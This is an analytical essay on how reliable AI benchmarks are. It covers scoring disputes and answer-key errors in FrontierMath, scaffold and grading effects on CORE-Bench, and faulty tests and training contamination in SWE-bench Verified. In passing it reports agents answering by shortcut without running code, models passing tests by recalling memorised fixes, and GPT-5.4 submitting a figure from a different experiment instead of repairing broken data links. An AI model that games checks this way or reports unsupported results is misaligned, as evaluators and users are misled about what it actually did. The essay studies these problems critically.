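OpenAI's method seems to have raised scores for older models too. A trader on Manifold noticed that OpenAI reported 5.8% for o1-mini on single attempts, whereas the original FrontierMath paper reported less than 2%.

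The 32% mattered because many people had bet on a threshold of 30%, including in Manifold's market *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*. Its resolution criteria accepted any credible report, including a blog post, of a score above 30.0% by any fully automated method. A trader cited o3-mini's 32%, and Manifold lists the market as having resolved YES on 31 January. That decision followed the rules, which did not require Epoch AI to reproduce the score.

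Other markets were less clear. Months later, on the page of a second market about the best score of 2025, two Manifold traders argued over whether an earlier market should have settled above 30% based on OpenAI's reported score. One of them, Bayesian, defended the decision because the survey behind the market asked about AI systems, which include a model running in an elaborate scaffold and making many attempts. Bayesian argued that the result would be cheating only if the system had checked its attempts against the recorded answers, and was about 95% sure that OpenAI had not done this. Bayesian thought Epoch AI's lower score came from the same model in a simpler setup.

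The trader bens replied that companies have every incentive to inflate their results, and that a benchmark score is useful only for comparing models tested in the same way. Bens argued that if a student takes a school entrance exam with unlimited time and internet access, their score means little when compared with anyone else's. Bayesian responded by citing Epoch AI's finding that companies' scores on GPQA Diamond matched Epoch AI's own scores. Bens thought this proved little because GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks to run and check.

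The traders were partly arguing about different questions. Bayesian was right that a score can be genuine without coming from a standard setup, and bens was right that OpenAI's 32% could not be ranked against Epoch AI's scores for other models. The market's wording determined which point mattered.

That wording varied widely even on one site. Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* was to use OpenAI's figure if both organisations published one, but OpenAI gave no FrontierMath score when it released o3. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* required a score on the standard benchmark as Epoch AI defined it, yet listed OpenAI's 25.2% as the last known score. In another Manifold market, traders asked whether Epoch AI's score or the highest reported score would count. The creator said that in a doubtful case an uninvolved person would guess which model was best.

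### What the survey counted, and at what cost

The market that Bayesian and bens were discussing copied its rules from a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the survey, which asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. The market deferred to AI Digest as its reference source. An AI system counted if it could realistically be deployed and had no unfair advantage over the people it was compared with. The rules on particular techniques were these:

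- Tools, scaffolds and extra computation were allowed, but internet access was not if the human solvers had none.
- A system could not submit several answers and take credit if any one was correct, because mathematicians normally have to commit to a single answer.
- The computation could not cost more than the wages of a person doing the same task to the same level.
- The organisers would adjust or disqualify a score if contamination had substantially raised it.

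Lifland thought that a majority vote among many attempts would be acceptable, since the system chooses its answer without seeing the recorded one. The cost rule was harder to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed the cost of its 25% score. In the comments on Manifold, Lifland worked out how much of o3's score should count by estimating the cost per problem for o3 and for people at two levels of performance, and assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the cost.

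| | Cost per problem at 8% | Cost per problem at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| o3, first estimate | $20 | $10,000 |
| o3, revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 |
| People | $200 | $1,000 |

At 8%, o3 is cheaper than people, and at 25% it is more expensive. The highest score that meets the rule is where the two lines cross. With *s* as the score in percent, the first estimate gives

log₁₀(o3's cost) = 1.30 + 0.159(*s* − 8)

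log₁₀(human cost) = 2.30 + 0.041(*s* − 8).

The two lines cross when *s* is about 16. In the revised estimate, the first line becomes 0.85 + 0.131(*s* − 8) and the crossing moves to about 24, which raises o3's accepted score by 8 points. The revision came mainly from Lifland reinterpreting an Epoch AI employee's remark as referring to the total cost rather than the cost per problem. Binksmith and colleagues listed the result as 24%, marked as unconfirmed because the cost was uncertain.

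The survey's rules allowed the Python tool and internal scaffold used for o3-mini, so neither was a reason to reject its 32% score. But here too, OpenAI had not published the figure needed to check whether the score met the cost limit.

### A forecast of 40% and a result of 40.7%

By the end of 2025 the dispute over 32% no longer affected the survey, because scores had risen well past that figure. The organisers used Epoch AI's evaluations to settle the FrontierMath question at 40.7%, compared with a median forecast of 40%. Epoch AI reports that 76.5% of the respondents' 80% confidence intervals contained the result, close to the intended share.

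The match is less impressive than it looks. A score of 40.7% corresponds to 118 of the 290 problems and has a standard error of almost 3 points, so 38% or 43% would have been unremarkable. The overall median also combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3, midway through a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

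The later group had a misleading starting point. The survey gave them a current score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's tests, but the final score came from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was about 19%. Starting from 24% instead of 19%, someone who correctly predicted a 22-point rise would have forecast about 46% instead of 41%. That five-point difference accounts for perhaps half of the later group's error.

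Forecasters on Metaculus also lowered their estimates. Early in 2025, the median of 15 forecasters on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. The latest estimate, with 22 forecasters, is 42.4%. By late October 2025, traders on Manifold expected too low a score, giving a 57% chance to a result below 35% and only 9% to one between 40% and 45%.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

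All these forecasts assumed that the answer key was nearly right. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid.

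After people had checked them, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI had corrected similar errors before. In January 2026 it found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem and regraded the stored answers. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and three other model settings had solved the problem but received no credit. A second Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%. It also found that the wording of one public example problem did not match its author's intent, and that the grader had marked several models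 wrong for correctly answering the question as written.

An error in a problem's statement can leave the recorded answer correct, and a model that guesses what the author meant can still earn the point. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that a public problem about prime numbers contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author agreed and corrected it, but noted that models had tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers, so they had apparently understood what was meant.

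### The same models before and after

All scores were higher on version 2 and the rankings were similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, lists two systems' Tier 4 scores on both versions. The scores come from several sources, including the leaderboard site LM Council, so the test conditions may not match exactly.

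| System | Tier 4, version 1 | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 35.4% | 72.5% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the lead shrank from almost 13 points to 3, which is less than the standard error of either new score. Google's system had also run on version 1 without the computation limits that applied to other models. If the milestone were 50% on Tier 4, both systems would have missed it on version 1 and reached it on version 2.

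Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise to the corrections. Judging by the problem counts, this seems possible only in an extreme case. The model solved 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1, and version 2 has 41 because seven were removed. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of those, and each of the 12 corrections had turned a failure into a success, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 71%, which is still slightly below its reported score.

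Part of the rise probably came from running the model again, because a model can solve different problems on each run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. A change in settings between the two GPT-5.5 tests could also have contributed.

A trend line through scores from both versions would be misleading. GPT-5.4 Pro set records on version 1 with 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% and 88% on the same tiers in version 2. Some of that increase comes from better mathematics and some from a better answer key, but these scores don't show how much each contributed.

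### How high could a perfect model have scored?

Errors in a benchmark create a score ceiling, the highest score that a perfect answerer could get. Let *f* be the share of problems with errors and *h* the share of those errors that are harmless, in the sense that a correct answer still earns the point. Then

ceiling = 1 − *f*(1 − *h*).

In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems, so *f* is 42.7%. The ceiling was 57.3% if none of the errors were harmless, 68% if a quarter were, and 79% if half were. Epoch AI called the errors critical, which suggests that most of them lowered scores, but the exact share is unknown.

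The lowest of these ceilings almost matches a result from October 2025, when Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by many models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Together, the runs solved 165 of the problems, or 57%. The best single run solved 29%.

Epoch AI wanted to know how much further the models of the time could get by trying again. It ran GPT-5 32 times and counted the problems solved at least once:

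| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Epoch AI also gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and every attempt failed. It put the limit for all models combined at 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it allowed 10% for errors in the benchmark and concluded that the other 20% or so was probably beyond the models of the time.

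A faulty answer key would produce much the same results. A model can attempt a wrongly graded problem any number of times without being marked correct, so its curve levels off just as it would if the remaining problems were too hard. Epoch AI's experiments could not distinguish between these two explanations.

The errors could explain the whole 57% only if the models of October 2025 had solved essentially every sound problem. Between 162 and 172 of the private problems were sound, depending on how many of the faulty problems (at most ten) were among the public ones. The 165 solved problems would have to include nearly all of the sound private ones.

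That seems unlikely. Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, still failed 13% of the corrected problems in June 2026. A pool of 127 runs has an advantage over a single model's score, but more runs might still have added new solutions to the pool. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool with web search, had solved 14 problems that no other system had, and the last doubling of its runs still raised its total by 4 points.

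More plausibly, errors explain most of the unsolved problems and difficulty explains the rest. For example, if a quarter of the errors were harmless, wrongly graded problems would account for 32 of the 43 percentage points that remained unsolved, and problems that were too hard would account for the other 11. Epoch AI's estimate that 20% of the benchmark was out of reach could be right only if nearly half of the errors were harmless. Counting how many of the 125 unsolved problems Epoch AI later corrected or removed would be a direct test.

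The ceiling also affects how to interpret the forecasts. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 293 forecasters and resolved as No. One consideration listed there was that the error rate was probably 10%, which would have left a ceiling of 90% and made the threshold reachable. With errors in 42.7% of the problems, a perfect model could have passed 85% only if about two thirds of the errors were harmless, so it may have been impossible from the start for the question to resolve as Yes.

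The survey's result of 40.7% is open to a similar doubt. If all 118 solved problems were sound, the best model at the end of 2025 had solved about 70% of the sound problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's review of the survey called an earlier forecast of 75% reasonable at the time but wrong. The forecast was wrong about the published score, but it may have been close to what the model could do. The survey's organisers had planned to use the original problems, with only small corrections, if the benchmark changed. They settled the question months before anyone knew how many corrections the benchmark needed.

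### Current scores

When version 2 appeared, Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores that Epoch AI reported, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its lead on Tiers 1 to 3 was unclear, because LM Council listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% and Fable 5 at 87.0%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Fable 5's lead on Tier 4 was wider, at 87.8% to 78.0%, but that tier now has only 41 private problems, and the standard errors were 5 and 6.5 points.

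Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5 in mathematics more generally. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record on its mathematics index, which combines several benchmarks. As of 17 November, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed no further corrections. Any errors that remain matter more now than when models scored 25%. A model at 88% on Tier 4 fails only about five problems, so two faulty problems would account for a large share of its failures.

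On 1 September, Epoch AI also announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that needs no recorded solutions. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026.

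## CORE-Bench: one model with two agent programs

Outsiders could only guess how much OpenAI's internal scaffold had added to its FrontierMath scores. CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the analyses of published papers, allows a more direct comparison of scaffolds. In late 2025 its maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they corrected the grading, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

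### Reproducing a paper from its code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws its tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, 45 for developing agents and 45 for testing them. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code and data and a README file with the authors' notes. It has to install the software the code needs, work out which command to run, run it, and find particular results in the output. For one question, the agent must report a neural network's test accuracy after the tenth round of training, and for others it must read a plot. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

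The papers came from CodeOcean, a site that hosts code others can run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice because it favours projects that are already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues also left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run. A perfect score would therefore show that an agent can rerun well-kept code, which is easier than reproducing a typical paper.

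The choice of agent program affected scores from the start. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, solved 6.7% of the hard tasks with GPT-4o. Siegel and colleagues spent a few days turning it into CORE-Agent by adding hints, such as installing the required software before running anything, and an automatic check on the format of the answer file. CORE-Agent solved 21.5% with the same model.

### Why the leaderboard used a common scaffold

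Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which includes CORE-Bench Hard. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had used the same scaffold to test at least four of the models they were interested in.

HAL therefore chose standard scaffolds for each benchmark and changed only the model. For CORE-Bench Hard, it used CORE-Agent and a "generalist" scaffold with no benchmark-specific instructions. CORE-Agent was rebuilt on smolagents, a Hugging Face library that works with many models. This approach assumes that a scaffold that suits one model will suit the others about as well. HAL's own results already gave some reason to doubt that. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold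 and OpenAI's models with SeeAct.

### From 42% to 95% in about a week

In late November 2025, HAL reported that Opus 4.5 had solved 19 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Agent, or 42.2%. An older model, Opus 4.1, had scored 51.1%. A few days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the maintainers that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. They confirmed that it solved 35 tasks, or 77.8%.

Carlini had also noticed grading errors. The maintainers checked the answers by hand. They accepted answers to eight tasks that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. This raised the score to 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks. On 3 December they announced the result under the title *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

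These counts are consistent if the agent had originally passed the removed task, which would leave 34 passes plus the eight regraded tasks. The agent could have passed that task without its dataset, since a later audit found many tasks whose answers an agent could pick up without running the code.

The maintainers had planned to open a private set of test papers once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5 reached that threshold only with both the switch to Claude Code and the regrading. Under the original grading, Claude Code fell just short. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 would have reached only 27 of 44 tasks, or 61%, even if all eight regraded tasks had been wrongly marked as failures there too. A forecasting question about an 80% score by the end of 2025 would have resolved No on the leaderboard's automatic scores and Yes on the hand-checked score.

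### What the automatic grader marked wrong

To set the accepted answers, Siegel and colleagues had run each paper's code three times. For a numerical result with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over *n* runs, the grader accepted any answer in the range

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

a 95% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the result of one more run. With three runs, *t* is 4.30 and the range is about *m* ± 5*s*. If the runs gave accuracies of 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918, for example, *s* would be 0.003 and the grader would accept anything from about 0.900 to 0.930.

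But if all three runs gave the same number, *s* was zero and the range shrank to a single value. The grader then rejected an answer that differed only in a distant decimal place, which can happen when a computer rounds intermediate results differently. *s* was zero for most questions, because only 17 of the benchmark's 181 had answers that varied between runs.

Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where the code wrote the full accuracy value to a text file and rounded it in a figure. The grader accepted only the rounded value, so an agent that reported the more precise one failed. In another task, the results contained three valid p-values and the question did not specify which to report.

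These faults had mattered little when the best agents scored around 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader could wrongly reject.

### How much came from the scaffold

The maintainers changed the scaffold first, which added 36 points, and then the grading, which added 18. The split could be different if the grading had changed first, because they checked only the Claude Code run by hand, and some of CORE-Agent's answers to the eight regraded tasks may also have been correct. The scaffold would account for 34 points (the difference between 61% and 95%) if all eight were correct, and more than 50 if none were.

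Three other Claude models ran in both scaffolds. The scores below use the original grading, and each CORE-Agent score is the better result from two reasoning settings.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four models in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. But with only 45 tasks and one run per score, each model's change in score between the two programs has a standard error of about 10 points, and only the change for Opus 4.5 is clearly more than chance. The apparent loss for Opus 4.1 is especially doubtful because the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also lists a run of that model at high reasoning effort that scored 42.2%, the same as in Claude Code. Still, the changes for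 Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 differ by 44 points, about three standard errors, so the effect of switching agent programs almost certainly depended on the model.

The maintainers were unsure why. They suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, had started to hold back stronger ones. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* provides some evidence against both ideas. It lists a score of only 33.3% for the model in the generalist scaffold, which lacks those instructions.

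On other tasks, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no advantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds by time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Code beat a simple loop of actions and results in 50.7% of statistical resamples. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, beat METR's own scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR suggests that such products are designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, though no user was present.

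### The corrected benchmark

Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's original developers, later audited all 45 tasks. They found that 15 had errors and that an agent could solve 20 by a shortcut. In one of those 20, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot, and it could guess the label from the plotting software's usual order of colours. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 had at least one. The errors mostly lowered scores and the shortcuts raised them, so the 95% score may have been too high or too low.

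The audit led to CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues tested three models on it in several scaffolds. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from many developers.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

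The gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent for Opus 4.5 was now three tasks, or less than 8 points, which could easily be chance. CORE-Agent's score had almost doubled. Regrading the eight original tasks could explain only part of that increase, and the rest must have come from the new mix of tasks, other corrections or changes in how the agents ran. The 36-point gap of December 2025 therefore can't be treated as a fixed difference between the two scaffolds.

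Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, but CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task and Claude Code had only 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures with the two Opus models were timeouts, including one where Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer.

GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex at the same reasoning effort, despite the extra time. For one task, GPT-5.4 had to report a measure of a classifier's accuracy. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex, the task's program crashed, but GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and ran the program to completion.

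Across all the scaffolds, agents that repaired the original code passed 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it. Agents repaired the code in 82% of cases in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent. Harder tasks may have prompted more rewrites, so these figures do not prove that rewriting caused the failures.

### Scaffold effects on software benchmarks

Scaffolds also change scores on SWE-bench Verified, separately from the faults in its tests. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved the score by up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, compared with 11 points for GPT-5. Weaker models can gain even more. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) obtained 33% for a version of DeepSeek R1 with Epoch AI's tools, while the model's developer reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. They noticed that some models often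 failed to call the tools they were given and so failed the whole task. Some scaffolds also generate several solutions and pick one, so part of what looks like a scaffold effect comes from extra computation.

An evaluator can raise the scores of existing models by improving its own scaffold. The changelog of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade to the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI then retested key models, and their scores improved significantly. Because it changed all three at once, nobody can tell how much the scaffold contributed. Epoch AI's default chart now shows only results from after the upgrade, which keeps the change of setup from looking like progress in the models.

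### Which scaffold for which milestone

Running all models in the same scaffold is better for testing whether one model has overtaken another, or how fast models have improved. SWE-bench does this with a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. If each company instead tunes a scaffold for its own model, the scores also reflect how much work the company put into tuning, and the tuning may exploit quirks of the benchmark.

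But identical conditions don't affect every model equally. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports tests by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, on a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% when both ran in a common scaffold that offered only a command line, but GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4% in the companies' own reports. GPT models scored 4 to 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in the common scaffold, whereas Opus models did about as well in the common scaffold as Anthropic had reported, or better.

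Evaluators can reduce this problem by running every model in the same few scaffolds and publishing all the scores. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 49 points in CORE-Agent. The gap between their best scores in any scaffold was less than 3 points, because GPT-5.4 reached 97.4% in Codex at higher reasoning effort. Taking the best score favours lucky runs, so a close result needs a second run. As another compromise, Epoch AI's scaffold for SWE-bench Verified gives all models the same simple loop, with one file-editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's.

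A tailored scaffold is more informative than a common one about whether AI can do something at all. One success under fair conditions shows that the ability exists, but a failure in a common scaffold may only mean that the scaffold was a poor fit. In November 2025, an existing product could already reproduce most of these papers, but anyone relying on the 42% score would have concluded that AI was far from being able to do so. The same reasoning applies to tests for dangerous abilities, where an underestimate is the more serious mistake. To keep tests with tailored scaffolds fair, developers should tune the scaffold on separate tasks, as Siegel and colleagues did with their 45 development papers, and report its cost and any human help.

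A claim about what customers can do with a product requires testing the version they use. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench v1.1 was about 40% higher in an older version of Codex than in a newer one.

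## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: when the tests are wrong

CORE-Bench's maintainers could check the grading of all 45 tasks by hand. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and for a year and a half AI companies relied on its automatic tests to show how well their models repair software. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of these tests rejected correct repairs, which suggests that scores were too low. In March the non-profit evaluator METR reported that about half of the repairs that passed would not have satisfied the software's maintainers, which suggests that scores were too high.

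### From a bug report to a graded task

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults in short posts called issues. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes unit tests. The project's maintainers review it and, if they accept it, merge it into the main code.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns these repairs from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. It can edit the files but never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that grade the result. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the human repair, so it checks whether the agent fixed the fault. The second group passes before and after the human repair, so it checks that the agent broke nothing else.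 The agent solves the task only if its code passes every test in both groups.

Grading by hidden tests works only if the tests check what the issue asks for. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The programmers discussing the fix decided to phase out the setting and show users a warning. The hidden test passes only if the warning matches word for word. An agent that has read only the user's report would have to guess both the decision and the wording.

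### How 1,699 tasks became 500

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, and worried that impossible tasks were making it underestimate them. In 2024 it recruited 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem.

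The developers flagged unclear issues in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, many of which had both faults, leaving about 539. From these it kept as many as possible that would take a person over an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. Only 45 of the 500 would take that long, and 196 would take under 15 minutes.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, so it would have reached a 30% milestone only on Verified. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

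Evaluators then ran different subsets of the 500, because some tests do not work reliably on every organisation's computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, and Epoch AI uses 484. The effect is usually small. For example, leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But it could be larger. A model that solves 357 of 477 tasks scores 74.8%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.4% to 76.0%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

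### Tests that reject correct repairs

In the six months before February 2026, the best published score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the tests caused the slowdown. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

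In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the agent must make the diagrams generated by pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show the data types that programmers have declared. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function created in the human-written fix but never named in the issue. If an agent solves the problem with a differently named function, the tests crash before they check anything.

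In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not request. For example, one task from the algebra library sympy involves a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The human fix addressed three issues and its tests cover all three, but models see only one. They often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

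OpenAI's 2024 review was supposed to remove tasks like these. It may have missed them partly because the reviewers were not necessarily experts on the projects. Strict tests are probably also easier to spot once strong models have written correct solutions that fail them.

### Models that had seen the answers

The issues and fixes in SWE-bench are public, so models can learn them in training. OpenAI first noticed this contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added a parameter with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

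The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from SWE-bench itself. Either way, it supplied a name that a programmer working only from the issue would have been unlikely to guess.

OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorised tasks. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the solution, and 15 turns to get the model being tested to reveal what it had memorised. Other models rated the replies and checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

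All three models had memorised some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to a piece of Django's login code. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment that another fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash gave word-for-word details of an issue and its fix when told only the task's ID. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on tasks they had seen, but did not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

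### A ceiling that models have passed

The formula used for FrontierMath also gives a score ceiling for Verified. Of its 500 tasks, 82 (16.4%) are faulty. If no correct solution could pass any of those 82, the ceiling is 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit should not lower the ceiling much, because o3 solved them consistently.

That ceiling applies to someone working only from the issue and the code. A contaminated model can exceed it if it has memorised the function name or extra behaviour that the tests require. For example, if the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82, a model that had memorised the same details could reach (418 + 31)/500, or 89.8%.

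Scores have since risen higher. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a company-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That corresponds to 475 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. We can't tell from the score alone how it did so. It may have remembered the repairs. But OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable without memory, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what a hidden test requires, for example by following the project's naming habits or by noticing related faults and fixing those too.

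### The forecast for 2025

AI Digest's survey also asked respondents to predict the best score on Verified by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%. As with FrontierMath, the starting point changed during the survey, from 55.0% to 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3.

In its review of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down. It cited estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty and noted that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. OpenAI's audit weakens both arguments, because it found faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks, and the 87% may include faulty tasks that models passed from memory.

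To reach 88%, a model had to solve 440 tasks, including at least 22 of the 82 faulty ones. If those faults made the tasks impossible to solve from the issue alone, a model could not have reached that score through skill at repairing software. The forecast was wrong for 2025, but the score was attainable, since Morph's September 2026 list has Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Fable 5 at 95.0%.

A rough calculation for GPT-5.2 suggests how much the faults mattered. Morph lists the model's score as 80.0%, or 400 tasks if OpenAI ran all 500. The calculation assumes that the 31 nearly impossible tasks GPT-5.2 solved were the only faulty ones it passed.

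| | Tasks | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty according to OpenAI | 82 | 31 | 38% |
| All others | 418 | 369 | 88% |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 80% |

Faulty tasks would then account for 51 of the model's 100 failures. The 88% in the second row matches the forecast only by coincidence. The true split could differ, because OpenAI may have counted the 31 over several runs. But if the split is even roughly right, Epoch AI was too quick to dismiss the faults as a reason for the low result.

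### What maintainers would have merged

METR examined the opposite question, whether repairs that pass the tests are good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models wrote for 95 of the 500 tasks. The models' test scores on these tasks were close to their scores on the whole benchmark.

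The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 appear to have passed the hidden tests and 31 to have failed. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, much as they would review any contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

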